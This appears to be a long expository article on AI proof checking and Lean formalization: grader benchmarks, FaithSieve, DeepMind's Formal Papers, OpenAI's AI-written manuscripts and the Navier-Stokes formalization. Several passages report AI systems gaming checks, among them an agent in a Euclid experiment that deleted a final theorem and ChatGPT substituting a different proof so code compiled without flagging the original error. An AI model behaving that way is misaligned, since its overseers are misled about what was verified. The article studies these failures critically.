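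The system mistranslated 22 of the 117 wrong steps (19%) but only 18 of the 1,038 correct ones (2%). In 12 cases it had silently repaired a slip, such as a missing transpose, because the student's version would not compile. Comparing the English translation with what they had written helped students catch these errors. They agreed with the experts on 83% of the mistranslated steps and recognized 99% of the system's inaccurate verdicts. But they often struggled to use a correct verdict. Experts judged that only 61 of 97 messages about individual steps explained the mistake as a human collaborator would. The rest fell short mainly because Lean's errors concerned details much smaller than the student's step.

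### Proving the conclusion without checking the steps

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, point out another way for a flawed step to escape. Suppose a written proof goes from a to b and then from b to c. A Lean proof of a → c shows that c follows from a, but it confirms neither written step. For example:

```
a:  n is divisible by 6
b:  n is divisible by 12
c:  n is divisible by 3
```

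Here a implies c, and b implies c, but a does not imply b, since 6 is not divisible by 12. A strong prover that has to get from a to c will prove c directly from a and never encounter the false step from a to b. Stronger provers can skip over larger errors in this way.

Their system, FaithSieve, therefore divides a proof into small transitions and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each one. A language model picks out suspicious transitions, about a third of them in one test, and writes each as a Lean statement. Another check compares the statement with the original wording. If the statement seems faithful, the system tries to prove it or, when the claim looks wrong, to prove its negation. A timeout doesn't count as evidence either way, whereas in StepProof and LeanSide a correct step that the prover can't handle looks like an error.

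In one example, a written solution derived the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a = 4/3. Lean proved that a is not 4/3. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. Wang and colleagues' prose explanation has 30a = 24 and a = 4/5, which is also wrong. This error does not affect the Lean proof, which only rules out 4/3.

FaithSieve was tested on 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level ones, all written by an older model, GPT-4o. Doctoral students in mathematics had marked the first wrong step in each faulty proof. Using GPT-5.4 as its underlying model, FaithSieve correctly identified the first error, or recognized that there was none, in 81.4% of the olympiad proofs and 84.5% of the university proofs. GPT-5.4 on its own did so in 72.3% and 75.0%.

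The system's gain on the olympiad proofs depended on several of its parts. Exact accuracy fell to 60.9% without the small transitions and to 73.4% without the formal checks. When the system used Lean but loosened the test of faithfulness, accuracy fell to 70.9%, below GPT-5.4 on its own. A Lean proof of the wrong statement is therefore worse than no Lean proof, because the system treats it as strong evidence.

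The faithfulness test is not very reliable. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and found 20 that did not match the original claim, and the test had passed 13 of those. Twenty is a small sample, but a test that caught only seven of them can't guarantee much. In a trial on 50 problems, FaithSieve also used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as a single direct judgement.

### Scores of AI proof graders

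Wang and colleagues also gave both sets of proofs to six models without any added machinery. In the table, "verdict" is the percentage of proofs that a model correctly classed as right or wrong, and "exact" also requires it to find the first error in a faulty proof.

| Model | University, verdict | University, exact | Olympiad, verdict | Olympiad, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.0 | 75.0 | 88.3 | 72.3 |
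| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.5 | 70.0 | 82.9 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0 | 64.5 | 89.1 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.0 | 72.0 | 71.1 | 48.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.5 | 61.0 | 76.0 | 53.7 |

These scores are less impressive than they look because 130 of the 200 university proofs are correct, so a grader that approved everything would get 65% of the verdicts right. The ranking of the models also depends on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro comes second at finding the first error in university proofs and last on olympiad proofs. All six models date from before the summer of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the best current graders can probably do better than the table shows.

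The difference between the two columns for each test matters to anyone who wants to repair a proof, because a grader, like a person, can reject a faulty proof for the wrong reason. Weber cites an earlier experiment in which six of thirteen mathematics students rejected a flawed proof, but only two had a legitimate reason.

Asking the same model several times helped very little. Five judgements by GPT-5.4 raised its exact score on the university proofs from 75% to 76%, and two critics with an adjudicator also reached 76%. In a test of Qwen3.5-9B on 200 other reasoning problems, a vote among 241 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. On 90 of the problems the model gave the same answer all 241 times. Voting removes random mistakes, but it can't correct for a step that the model consistently misreads.

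*QEDBench* (2026), a benchmark for proofs at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level, addresses the problem that AI judges can easily grade many proofs but agree poorly with experts. Such benchmarks are limited in size because experts must grade the proofs first.

### Missed errors against false alarms

Overall accuracy hides a difference between Sun's agent and FaithSieve. Compared with a single reading of the whole text, Sun's agent missed fewer errors, while FaithSieve mainly raised fewer false alarms:

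| Reviewer and test | Faulty proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.4, whole text, First Proof | 2 of 10 | 3.67 of 11 |
| Sun's agent, First Proof | 0 of 10 | 3 of 11 |
| GPT-5.4, whole text, olympiad | 8 of 197 | 33 of 153 |
| FaithSieve, olympiad | 8 of 197 | 14 of 153 |
| GPT-5.4, whole text, university | 4 of 70 | 22 of 130 |
| FaithSieve, university | 6 of 70 | 9 of 130 |
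| LeanSide, student proofs | no count given | 15 of 56 |

The contrast may arise because the two systems handle uncertainty differently. Sun's agent rejects a proof if it can't close every step, so uncertainty leads to false alarms. FaithSieve treats an inconclusive check as no evidence, and a successful Lean proof can clear a step that looked suspicious. These results don't suggest that adding Lean to an AI reviewer makes it miss fewer errors. On the university proofs, the reviewer with Lean missed two more errors, although a difference that small could be chance.

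Whether missed errors or false alarms matter more depends on the use. A mathematician who builds on a result may lose months to a missed error, while false alarms can occupy all the referees available to an editor with a thousand submissions. Suppose 50 of those thousand proofs are faulty and FaithSieve performs as it did on the university set. It would flag about 46 of the faulty proofs and 66 correct ones, so most of its warnings would be false. Most of its warnings in the test were right because 35% of the proofs were faulty.

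The perfect score on ten faulty proofs in Sun's test is compatible with a substantial rate of missed errors. A reviewer that misses one faulty proof in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time. Sun ran each reviewer three times, but this does not reduce the uncertainty because every run used the same 21 proofs.

The choice of proofs also affects the results. Sun picked eight of the ten faulty proofs because experts had identified unambiguous breakdowns in them, so the test was unlikely to include mistakes too subtle for the experts to notice. The errors in FaithSieve's test proofs are GPT-4o's, and a newer model is likely to make fewer and less obvious ones. LeanSide's developers had prepared lemmas for the same questions that the students answered. In all these tests, human readers supplied the correct answers. Such readers agree well about clear mistakes, but the experiments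 on mathematicians found that they do not agree well about how large a gap a proof may have.

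## Errors that formalization found in published and AI-written papers

Experts marked the faulty proofs in advance for the tests of reviewers, but nobody has done so for the research literature. Referees have approved most published papers, so an error that formalization finds in one is usually an error that human readers missed. When people did all the formalizing by hand, they found such errors one paper at a time. In 2026 AI systems began translating thousands of papers into Lean, and they have reported false results in more than a thousand. People have checked very few of these reports.

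### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

In the first week of December 2026, Google DeepMind released a collection called Formal Papers, with no launch post. It holds 27,939 mathematics and computer science papers that AI has rewritten in Lean. Noles reports in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* that 27,286 of the entries list Gemini 4 as the model and that 94% of the papers date from 2020 or later. The collection has 42 repositories covering different periods, the earliest before 1500, but 19 of them still contain only a readme and a licence.

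No file contains `sorry`, so every formal proof is complete. When Gemini can't prove a theorem as it has written it, it sometimes looks for a counterexample and has Lean check it, according to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The results go into a section headed "Refuted Key Results". By Noles's figures, 1,109 entries (4.0%) have such a section. The share is 2.1% for mathematics papers and 5.9% for computer science papers.

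The heading promises more than Lean can deliver. Lean has confirmed that a formal statement is false, and the paper is wrong only if that statement means what the author meant. Suppose an author announces that "number" will mean a whole number greater than 1, and then writes that every number has a prime divisor. An AI system that overlooks the announcement might write:

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ n
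```

This is false because 1 has no prime divisor, and Lean will accept a proof that it is false, even though the author has made no mistake.

Google DeepMind warns against treating a mismatch between a paper and its formalization as an error in the paper. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) lists implicit assumptions, mathematical conventions and translation errors by the AI system as other possible causes. The front page of Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* calls the collection experimental and asks people to verify the statements, the remarks and the wording of cited theorems. Little of this verification has happened yet. The files that accompany each paper are labeled "agent-reviewed", meaning an AI agent reviewed them, and "not-contacted", meaning nobody has contacted the paper's authors.

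Many papers rely on large theorems that nobody has formalized, and the collection adds these "megatheorems" as axioms. Any proof or refutation that uses a megatheorem therefore holds only if the megatheorem is true as stated, and the files record which megatheorems each paper depends on. If Gemini stated one slightly too strongly, as the agent in Wirtz's Euclid experiment did with some of its axioms, Lean may accept a refutation of a true result.

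Most entries also include milder criticism. In *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a reader's contribution to the Czech site Root.cz, miho reports that 75% have remarks about wording or other minor reservations. miho counts only 25,031 papers but reports the same 4% for refuted results. The high share with minor reservations is not surprising, since many of the remarks may only record conventions and side conditions that authors leave out on purpose.

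It isn't clear from the counts why computer science papers get the label almost three times as often as mathematics papers. They may contain more errors, since many appear at conferences with short reviewing periods. They may also be harder to translate, because a description of an algorithm often leaves more details for the reader to fill in than a theorem in algebra does.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

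An AI system wrote both the papers and the Lean code in OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model and says that the company took advice on the release from a group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study. The repository has rules for revising and citing the manuscripts.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. The 722 manuscripts concern 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI claims complete solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs, and 78 are counterexamples.

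OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, a special case of the Hodge conjecture. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 other manuscripts, a number that Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

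Proof checkers are good at catching sign errors. For example, the equation a − (b − c) = a − b − c is false unless c = 0. A reader may miss the error in a long calculation, but Lean requires a proof of every equation, and this one has none. However, Buzzard notes in Xena that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code.

The manuscripts with Lean code are probably safer, but the withdrawals are almost no evidence for this. The three withdrawals had a common cause, so they count as one event, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so a manuscript picked at random would more likely than not have none. Lean code for the two dependent manuscripts would not necessarily have helped either. If it had assumed the faulty construction from the first manuscript, Lean would have accepted everything built on it.

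The figures for how much of the release Lean has checked seem to disagree. Buzzard writes that around 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, which would be about 325, and later speaks of 290 theorems with Lean code. The first figure probably counts manuscripts and the second counts main results. The release has almost two manuscripts per problem, and several can belong to one theorem, so 325 manuscripts could easily contain only 290 main results. Leech and colleagues give a third figure, 42% with a "complete Lean certificate", which would be about 303 manuscripts if the percentage refers to manuscripts.

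"Complete" is an overstatement in any case, because Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. That leaves about 252, or 87%. One of the 38 comes from a paper that claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture compares the multiplicities of two related rings, which are whole numbers that measure how badly behaved a ring is at a point. The main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard thinks the corollary is impressive in its own right, but a reader who sees the Lean code might well assume that Lean has checked the conjecture.

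OpenAI never claimed that it had. Buzzard's impression is that the company decided to publish while some formalizations were unfinished and included whatever it had. For the other 252 theorems, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the written one. Leech and colleagues wrote in October that nobody had confirmed that any of these statements matched. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that people had not yet done the necessary tests systematically, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. Even a matching statement does not establish that the written argument is correct, as Bastounis and colleagues showed for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

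### Single errors and what became of the theorems

The best-documented case from Formal Papers is an error in a 2018 paper by Noam Zeilberger, who works on logic and programming languages. The Lean version exposed a faulty step in one lemma's proof and included an easy fix. Zeilberger confirmed the error in December 2026 and wrote that the mistake and the correct argument were both obvious in hindsight.

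Zeilberger suspects that the referees missed the error because the lemma was true, so they believed it and read the proof a bit too fast. Weber's mathematicians similarly accepted a claim after trying one example. A reader who already believes the conclusion has little reason to test the step that leads to it, whereas Lean requires a proof of that step however plausible it looks. Zeilberger thinks that formalizing the results from the start would have caught the mistake. In later work, Zeilberger, Tarmo Uustalu and Niccolò Veltri formalized their results as they went, using the proof assistant Agda.

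The 4% figure covers only "Refuted Key Results", so it leaves out faulty proofs of true lemmas, as in Zeilberger's case. An author or referee would still want to know about such errors.

**A minimum that may not exist.** A paper on Bayesian learning did get the label. Parts of its argument take for granted that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits the data, has a smallest value. In the notation of sequents, the missing proof obligation is:

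```
Γ  ⊢  some x has L(x) ≤ L(y) for every y
```

Naproche would require a proof that such an x exists at the words "take an x such that". According to 新智元, Gemini found a loss function that keeps falling towards 0 as x grows without reaching it. The function e^(−x) behaves like this. Its value at x + 1 is always smaller than its value at x, so it has no minimum.

Several of the paper's theorems depended on the assumption. Gemini wrote the counterexample in Lean, added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems. In its notes, it classed the problem as repairable. A referee could understandably overlook the error, because the step is correct in the most familiar setting: a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval always has a smallest value.

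Ergodic theorems describe how the average of a quantity behaves when a system runs for a long time. miho describes a 2025 study of such theorems in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics*. According to the paper, certain averages should approach 1. In the AI system's counterexample, the real part of these averages stays at 1/2, so they are always at least 1/2 away from 1.

Gemini proposed a repair that uses a different method of approximation. It also listed other problems in the paper that it had no repair for, so the paper remains in doubt. The disputed claim is also in the published version, whereas some objections in the collection could come from an outdated preprint.

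**A rule that adds nothing.** miho's other example is a paper on computational complexity from the proceedings of ICALP 2026, a refereed conference. Its authors extend a system of proof rules and credit the extended system with more power than the original. Gemini's objection is that the added rule already follows from the old ones. A simple rule with this defect is:

```
from   Γ ⊢ A → B,   Γ ⊢ B → C   and   Γ ⊢ A
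infer  Γ ⊢ C
```

Using modus ponens twice gives the same result, so the new rule saves one line each time but proves nothing new. If the objection is right, the paper does not prove that its extension is a real one. The objection affects three claims, and Gemini offered no repair.

These two examples are weaker evidence than Zeilberger's because miho took them from other websites and neither comes with a reply from the authors. The counterexamples are specific enough for a specialist to test, but the specialist would also have to check that Gemini applied the definitions correctly.

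An AI system can also look for errors without Lean. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI over several months to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five papers, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. Some of these papers stated theorems that have counterexamples.

One of the five papers was Castillo-Ramirez's own, written with Ramón Ruiz-Medina and published in *Semigroup Forum* in 2023. It deals with maps that respect a group of symmetries acting on a finite set. The kernel of a map records which elements the map sends to the same place. If a map that respects the symmetries merges x with y, it must also merge the images of x and y under each symmetry, which restricts the possible kernels. The proof of Theorem 17 described some of these kernels wrongly. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol pointed out the error and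 said the theorem still seems to hold with the correct description.

Ruiz-Medina had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Castillo-Ramirez had wondered for some time whether the calculation was right, so the authors already doubted a passage that the referees had accepted. The theorem's status is also less settled than that of Zeilberger's lemma, because nobody has checked the corrected calculation with a proof checker.

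All five mistakes the system reported were real, which is encouraging, but five is a small sample. If three in ten of its reports were false, it would still get five right in a row about 17% of the time. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. The method is attractive because a reader can check a concrete objection, such as a lemma failing for n = 2, in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

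People found some of the errors while formalizing a paper for other reasons. Sébastien Gouëzel was working in Isabelle on a theorem by Vladimir Shchur when he found a gap in the published proof. The theorem limits how far a nearly shortest path can stray from a shortest one in certain curved spaces. Gouëzel and Shchur closed the gap together, and the theorem stands. In 2026, a formalization in Lean revealed an error in work on the two-Higgs-doublet model, a theory in particle physics that adds a second Higgs field to the standard one. The error invalidated a theorem about when the model is stable.

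The cases with enough detail to classify look like this:

| What was missing or wrong | Where | What became of the result | Who has confirmed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inference in the proof of a lemma | Zeilberger's 2018 paper | True, with a new argument | The author |
| The exact description of some maps | *Semigroup Forum* paper | Seems to hold | Both authors |
| A sign | OpenAI's manuscripts | Three manuscripts withdrawn | OpenAI |
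| The existence of a minimum | Bayesian learning paper | True with an added condition | Gemini and Lean only |
| A step to a limit | Ergodic theorems paper | One repair proposed, other problems open | Gemini and Lean only |
| A proof that a new rule adds power | Complexity paper | Three claims in doubt | Gemini and Lean only |

Of these errors, only the missing minimum is a simple side condition, like b ≠ 0 in the √2 proof. An author can fix it by adding an assumption to the theorem, which narrows the result. The faulty inference and the wrong description of kernels needed a new argument, but the theorem statements did not change. Fukui's paper on magic squares, which has a gap nobody has closed, is among the more serious cases.

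The table is weak evidence that errors are usually harmless, because the two results that survived intact are the ones whose authors wrote about them in public. Authors have less to lose by being open about a mistake that did no damage than about one that makes a main theorem false. Zeilberger called his "low-stakes egg on my face".

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The best-known case in which people formalized a proof to look for an error and found none began with Scholze's doubts about one of his own proofs. The theorem is about "liquid" vector spaces and is part of a new foundation for mathematical analysis that Scholze had developed with Dustin Clausen. Scholze proposed the check, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, on December 5, 2020, and the team finished it in Lean on July 14, 2022. According to Lee, Johan Commelin led the project, with many contributions from Adam Topaz and Scholze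 and help from more than twenty other people.

The theorem was correct. The team finished the part that worried Scholze most in about six months and spent another year on the rest. They worked from a detailed outline of his argument, so their success supports the written proof as well as the theorem.

Scholze publicly doubted a proof that was sound, but Zeilberger's referees found nothing wrong with the flawed proof of his lemma. Confidence in an argument evidently isn't a reliable guide to whether it has a gap. Two cases can't establish how often people misjudge proofs, but they suggest that checking only the proofs people doubt would miss errors like Zeilberger's.

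The Liquid Tensor Experiment is an unusual case of a formalization that became famous for confirming a proof. It drew attention because the proof's author was a Fields medallist who had said in advance that he was unsure of it. When a formalization of an ordinary paper finds no errors, hardly anyone hears about it, so errors are overrepresented among the cases that people discuss.

### Why the counts give no error rate

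The 4% figure for Formal Papers, which spread quickly online and is easily read as the share of papers that are wrong, depends heavily on what counts as an error. By comparison, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports on a late-2025 study that used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective errors in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. The checker flagged at least one error in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper. Just over half of the flagged errors were in mathematics or formulas, including misprinted equations.

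| Check | What counts | Papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Papers | A key result refuted in its formal version | 4.0% |
| Formal Papers | Lesser remarks | 75% |
| GPT-5 checker, AI papers | Any objective error | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 checker, papers at the NeurIPS conference | An error that could affect how readers interpret the results | 30.8% |
| Castillo-Ramirez | A mistake reported by AI and confirmed by a mathematician | 5 of a few dozen |

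Only Castillo-Ramirez's row rests on a mathematician checking every flag. For the rest, the true number of errors could be higher or lower.

The true total could be lower because some flags in Formal Papers come from mistranslations, and nobody has published a check of how many. It could also be higher because a paper without the label may still contain errors. Gemini may have bypassed a faulty step, as the strong provers that Wang and colleagues describe can do. Formalization also misses an error in a cited theorem if it assumes the theorem as an axiom. There are 26,830 unlabelled papers, so each 1% of them with a false result would add 268 papers to the total.

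The collection isn't a random sample of the literature either. Nearly all of it is recent, and it includes preprints that no referee has seen. It may also leave out papers that Gemini could not formalize without `sorry`. Those could easily have more errors than the rest, since an attempt to formalize a proof can fail because the proof is wrong.

OpenAI's release has the opposite difficulty, because its figures cover only the first four days. Three withdrawals and 14 repairs make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, but few people can have read more than a handful of them in that time. The number can only rise as more mathematicians work through the papers.

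To estimate an error rate, specialists would have to examine a random sample of the papers with the label and another of those without it. Suppose they took 100 of each, confirmed 40 of the refutations, and found false results in three of the unlabelled papers. Scaled up, that would mean about 440 faulty papers with the label and 800 without it, or about 4.5% of the collection. The total would be close to the current 4%, but most of the errors would be in papers that Gemini had passed. It would also be very uncertain, because with three errors in a sample of 100, the true share of unlabelled papers with false results could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, or about 170 to 2,300 papers.

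Journals rarely publish corrections, so corrections can't fill the gap. Castillo-Ramirez writes that experts know of many mistakes that nobody has written down, and proposes a public record for each paper that lists reported mistakes and whether each has been confirmed or fixed. Castillo-Ramirez would also like journals to run an AI check on submitted papers, so that referees can look at any concrete objections before publication.

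## When the formal proof differs from the written one

Lean can accept a formal version of a paper that doesn't match the original. In some cases the formal theorem has a different meaning from the written one, so its proof doesn't establish what the author claimed. In others the theorem is right but Lean has checked a different argument for it, as with Euclid's Proposition 6.

### Statements with the wrong meaning

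Buzzard's post on Xena contains a definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In essence it reads:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem requires a, b and c to be positive.

Anyone who tried to prove this version would soon discover the mistake, because a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes a theorem weaker is harder to notice. Suppose the definition did require positive numbers but also accidentally required a = b. The theorem would then be only that 2aⁿ never equals cⁿ, which is true and only slightly harder to prove than the irrationality of √2. Lean would accept a proof, and the result would still be named `FermatsLastTheorem`.

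At the extreme, a theorem is vacuous if nothing satisfies its hypotheses. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, takes the fact that every prime greater than 2 is odd and gives a bad translation of it:

```
theorem primes_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

No prime equals 4, so there is no case to check, and Lean accepts a two-step proof. It would also accept a proof that such a prime is even.

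Vacuous statements are less obvious in practice. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes an open collection of research problems stated in Lean, which Google DeepMind and others maintain. One early entry defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficient of xⁱ is odd for every i. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every i, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial fits this definition, so anything would be true of "every polynomial with odd coefficients". The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only up to the polynomial's degree.

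A false statement can't be proved, so a proof is also evidence that the statement was formalized correctly. Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is right. If the definitions had left out one of the sporadic groups, the theorem would be false and Lean would have rejected any proof. However, the proof is no evidence against a definition that is too broad, because that would make it easier to show that every finite simple group is on the list.

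A proof can sometimes establish the intended theorem even when the formal statement contains a mistake. The formal version of Erdős Problem 124 had an extra hypothesis that nobody intended, but the AI system Aristotle didn't use it, so the proof also holds without it.

### How often statements are wrong

Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 wrong statements so far. *Formal Conjectures* sorts them by cause:

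| Cause | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The translator misrepresented the source | 140 | A hypothesis in the source is missing |
| The translator overlooked how Lean treats numbers or operations | 103 | Coefficients above the degree are 0 |
| The source relied on an unstated convention | 23 | A question about all N was meant only for large N |
| The source contained a copying error | 15 | "Equal to ℵ₀" instead of "at most ℵ₀" |
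| Lean grouped the symbols differently | 9 | A misplaced bracket in a limit |
| The source was mathematically wrong or not as intended | 1 | Erdős Problem 728 |

About 87% of the errors arose in translating accurate, explicit sources. The unstated conventions that make written proofs hard to formalize account for only 8%. That share would probably be higher for research papers, because many entries in the collection come from lists of problems that people have already tried to state carefully.

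The collection has 7,559 statements, so there has been about one fix for every 26. An audit of 100 statements from an early frozen version found a higher error rate, with at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could lead to a system being credited with a theorem it hadn't proved. Experts in both Lean and the subject had already reviewed these statements, a safeguard that most AI translations lack.

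The maintainers look for errors by having AI systems try to prove and disprove the statements. When a system succeeds on a supposedly open problem, the statement is usually wrong. This method can expose statements that are too weak as well as false ones, because a quick proof of a famous conjecture is suspicious. It works less well for a new theorem, since nobody knows how hard the proof should be. The maintainers also ask for small test theorems about each new definition. A test that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition.

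Without such precautions the results can be much worse. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reactions of Lean users. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy could not find one formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and thought the system had succeeded only on results already in Mathlib. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI systems. Two readers' verdicts on two of the books don't give an error rate for all 26, but they show that tens of thousands of compiling declarations can contain very little correct translation.

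AI companies also translate problems in bulk to train their provers. According to *Lecture 6*, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof project translated about a million competition problems, and the developers of Goedel-Prover translated 1.64 million statements, which is too many for people to read. A wrong statement does less harm in training than in a published theorem, because a system can still learn from proving it, but the system learns little from being rewarded for proving vacuous theorems.

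### How to measure a translation

The share of translations that compile is easy to count but is a poor measure of whether they preserve meaning, and comparing texts is no better. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many prime numbers", which differ by one word. Both are true, and Lean would accept a proof of either. For this reason, Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *ProofBridge*, treat BLEU, a score based on overlapping phrases, as an unreliable measure of formal translations.

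Jana and colleagues count a translation of a theorem and its proof as correct if Lean accepts the proof and an AI system shows in Lean that the translated theorem and the intended one imply each other. Their system improved on the model it was built from by 31.14% on the equivalence test but only 1.64% on the compilation test, so a comparison based only on compiling would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

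The equivalence test has two weaknesses: it requires a formal version that somebody already trusts, and in logic any two true statements imply each other. A prover that can produce Euclid's proof can show that "there are infinitely many odd numbers" is equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes" by proving both. Without restrictions, a stronger prover would make the test worse, so the test is informative only if the prover is limited to simple steps that connect the two statements.

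*LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model compare each formal statement with the source before a prover works on it. The model approves the statement or sends it back for redrafting. The system then locks approved statements so that a prover that gets stuck can't weaken them. Locking would have prevented some of the agent's changes in the Euclid experiment, such as deleting the final theorem. But the comparison depends on the model's judgement, and FaithSieve's similar check missed most of the wrong statements.

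Some systems, like LeanSide, translate the Lean code back into prose to compare it with the original proof. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone then also has to verify that the new prose matches the code and that its reasoning matches the original.

None of these tests of statements checks the proof. Jana and colleagues' equivalence test, for example, compares only the theorems, so a translation can pass even if its proof is completely different from the written one.

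### From a wrong proof to a correct one

Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a true theorem with a bad proof. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The bad proof counts −1 as a double root and 1 as a single root, when it should be the other way round:

```
claimed:  x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²
correct:  x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)²(x + 1)
```

At x = 0, the left side is 1 but the claimed product is −1. The proof's next step, that both factors are nonnegative, is also wrong because x − 1 is negative for x < 1. The theorem follows immediately from the correct factorization, since a square is never negative and x + 1 ≥ 0.

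They asked for Lean code that expressed this argument and compiled, which was impossible because Lean can't accept a false factorization. ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factorization. A user who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that Lean had confirmed the original argument.

In a second example, the written proof was correct. It changes coordinates to make a symmetric matrix A diagonal, then shows that the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum. ChatGPT's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates. It instead writes the sum as the sum of all products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, each of which equals the square aᵢⱼ² by symmetry. This is arguably the better proof, but Lean never checked the change of coordinates in the written one.

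Bastounis and colleagues attribute both results to how such systems work. The AI revises its proof until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. If the written argument is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the system has to find another argument or give up. Even when the written argument is right, another proof may be easier to write in Lean, and the procedure does not favour the original.

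These two conversations, both with the same model, can't show how often this happens. In the first, a good assistant would simply have pointed out the error.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its code

OpenAI's proof is a much larger example. According to the company's announcement, which Willison quotes on his blog, an internal model found the proof on September 5, 2026, about 88 hours after the first agents started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

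Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies between two passages of the paper and the code, and it reported some within about three minutes for each passage. Their prompts mentioned their suspicion, which could have encouraged false reports, but they also went through the passages by hand.

**Four derivatives or five.** Lemma 8.6 concerns an equation Nφ = F, where F is a known smooth function on a torus (a square with opposite edges glued together), φ is the solution, and N is the derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the solution and its first m derivatives by those of F. Writing ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size of F and its derivatives up to order m, the two versions are:

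```
paper:  ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
Lean:   ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅
```

C and K are constants that depend on m. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from a sum over waves. Both proofs break F into waves with frequencies k, which form a two-dimensional grid. Solving the equation can enlarge the wave at frequency k by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by about |k|ᵐ. If r derivatives of F are bounded, the wave is no larger than about (1 + |k|)⁻ʳ to begin with. The bound on φ is therefore a sum of terms of size

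```
(1 + |k|)^(m + 1 − r)
```

On a two-dimensional grid, this sum is finite if the exponent is below −2. The paper uses r = m + 4, which gives an exponent of −3, while the Lean code uses r = m + 5, which gives −4. Two other theorems in the code also require m + 5.

This calculation shows that four derivatives are enough, so the mismatch doesn't point to an error in the paper. It doesn't affect the final theorem either, because F has derivatives of every order. But Lean has not checked the bound that the paper states.

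**A different pressure estimate.** The other passage belongs to a proof that two solutions of the equations must have the same velocity. It considers the difference between the two velocities, w, and between the two pressures, π, and has to bound an integral near the edge of a large ball of radius R:

```
paper:  |∫ π w·∇χ| ≤ (C/R) · [(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)]
Lean:   |∫ π w·∇χ| ≤ C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)]
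```

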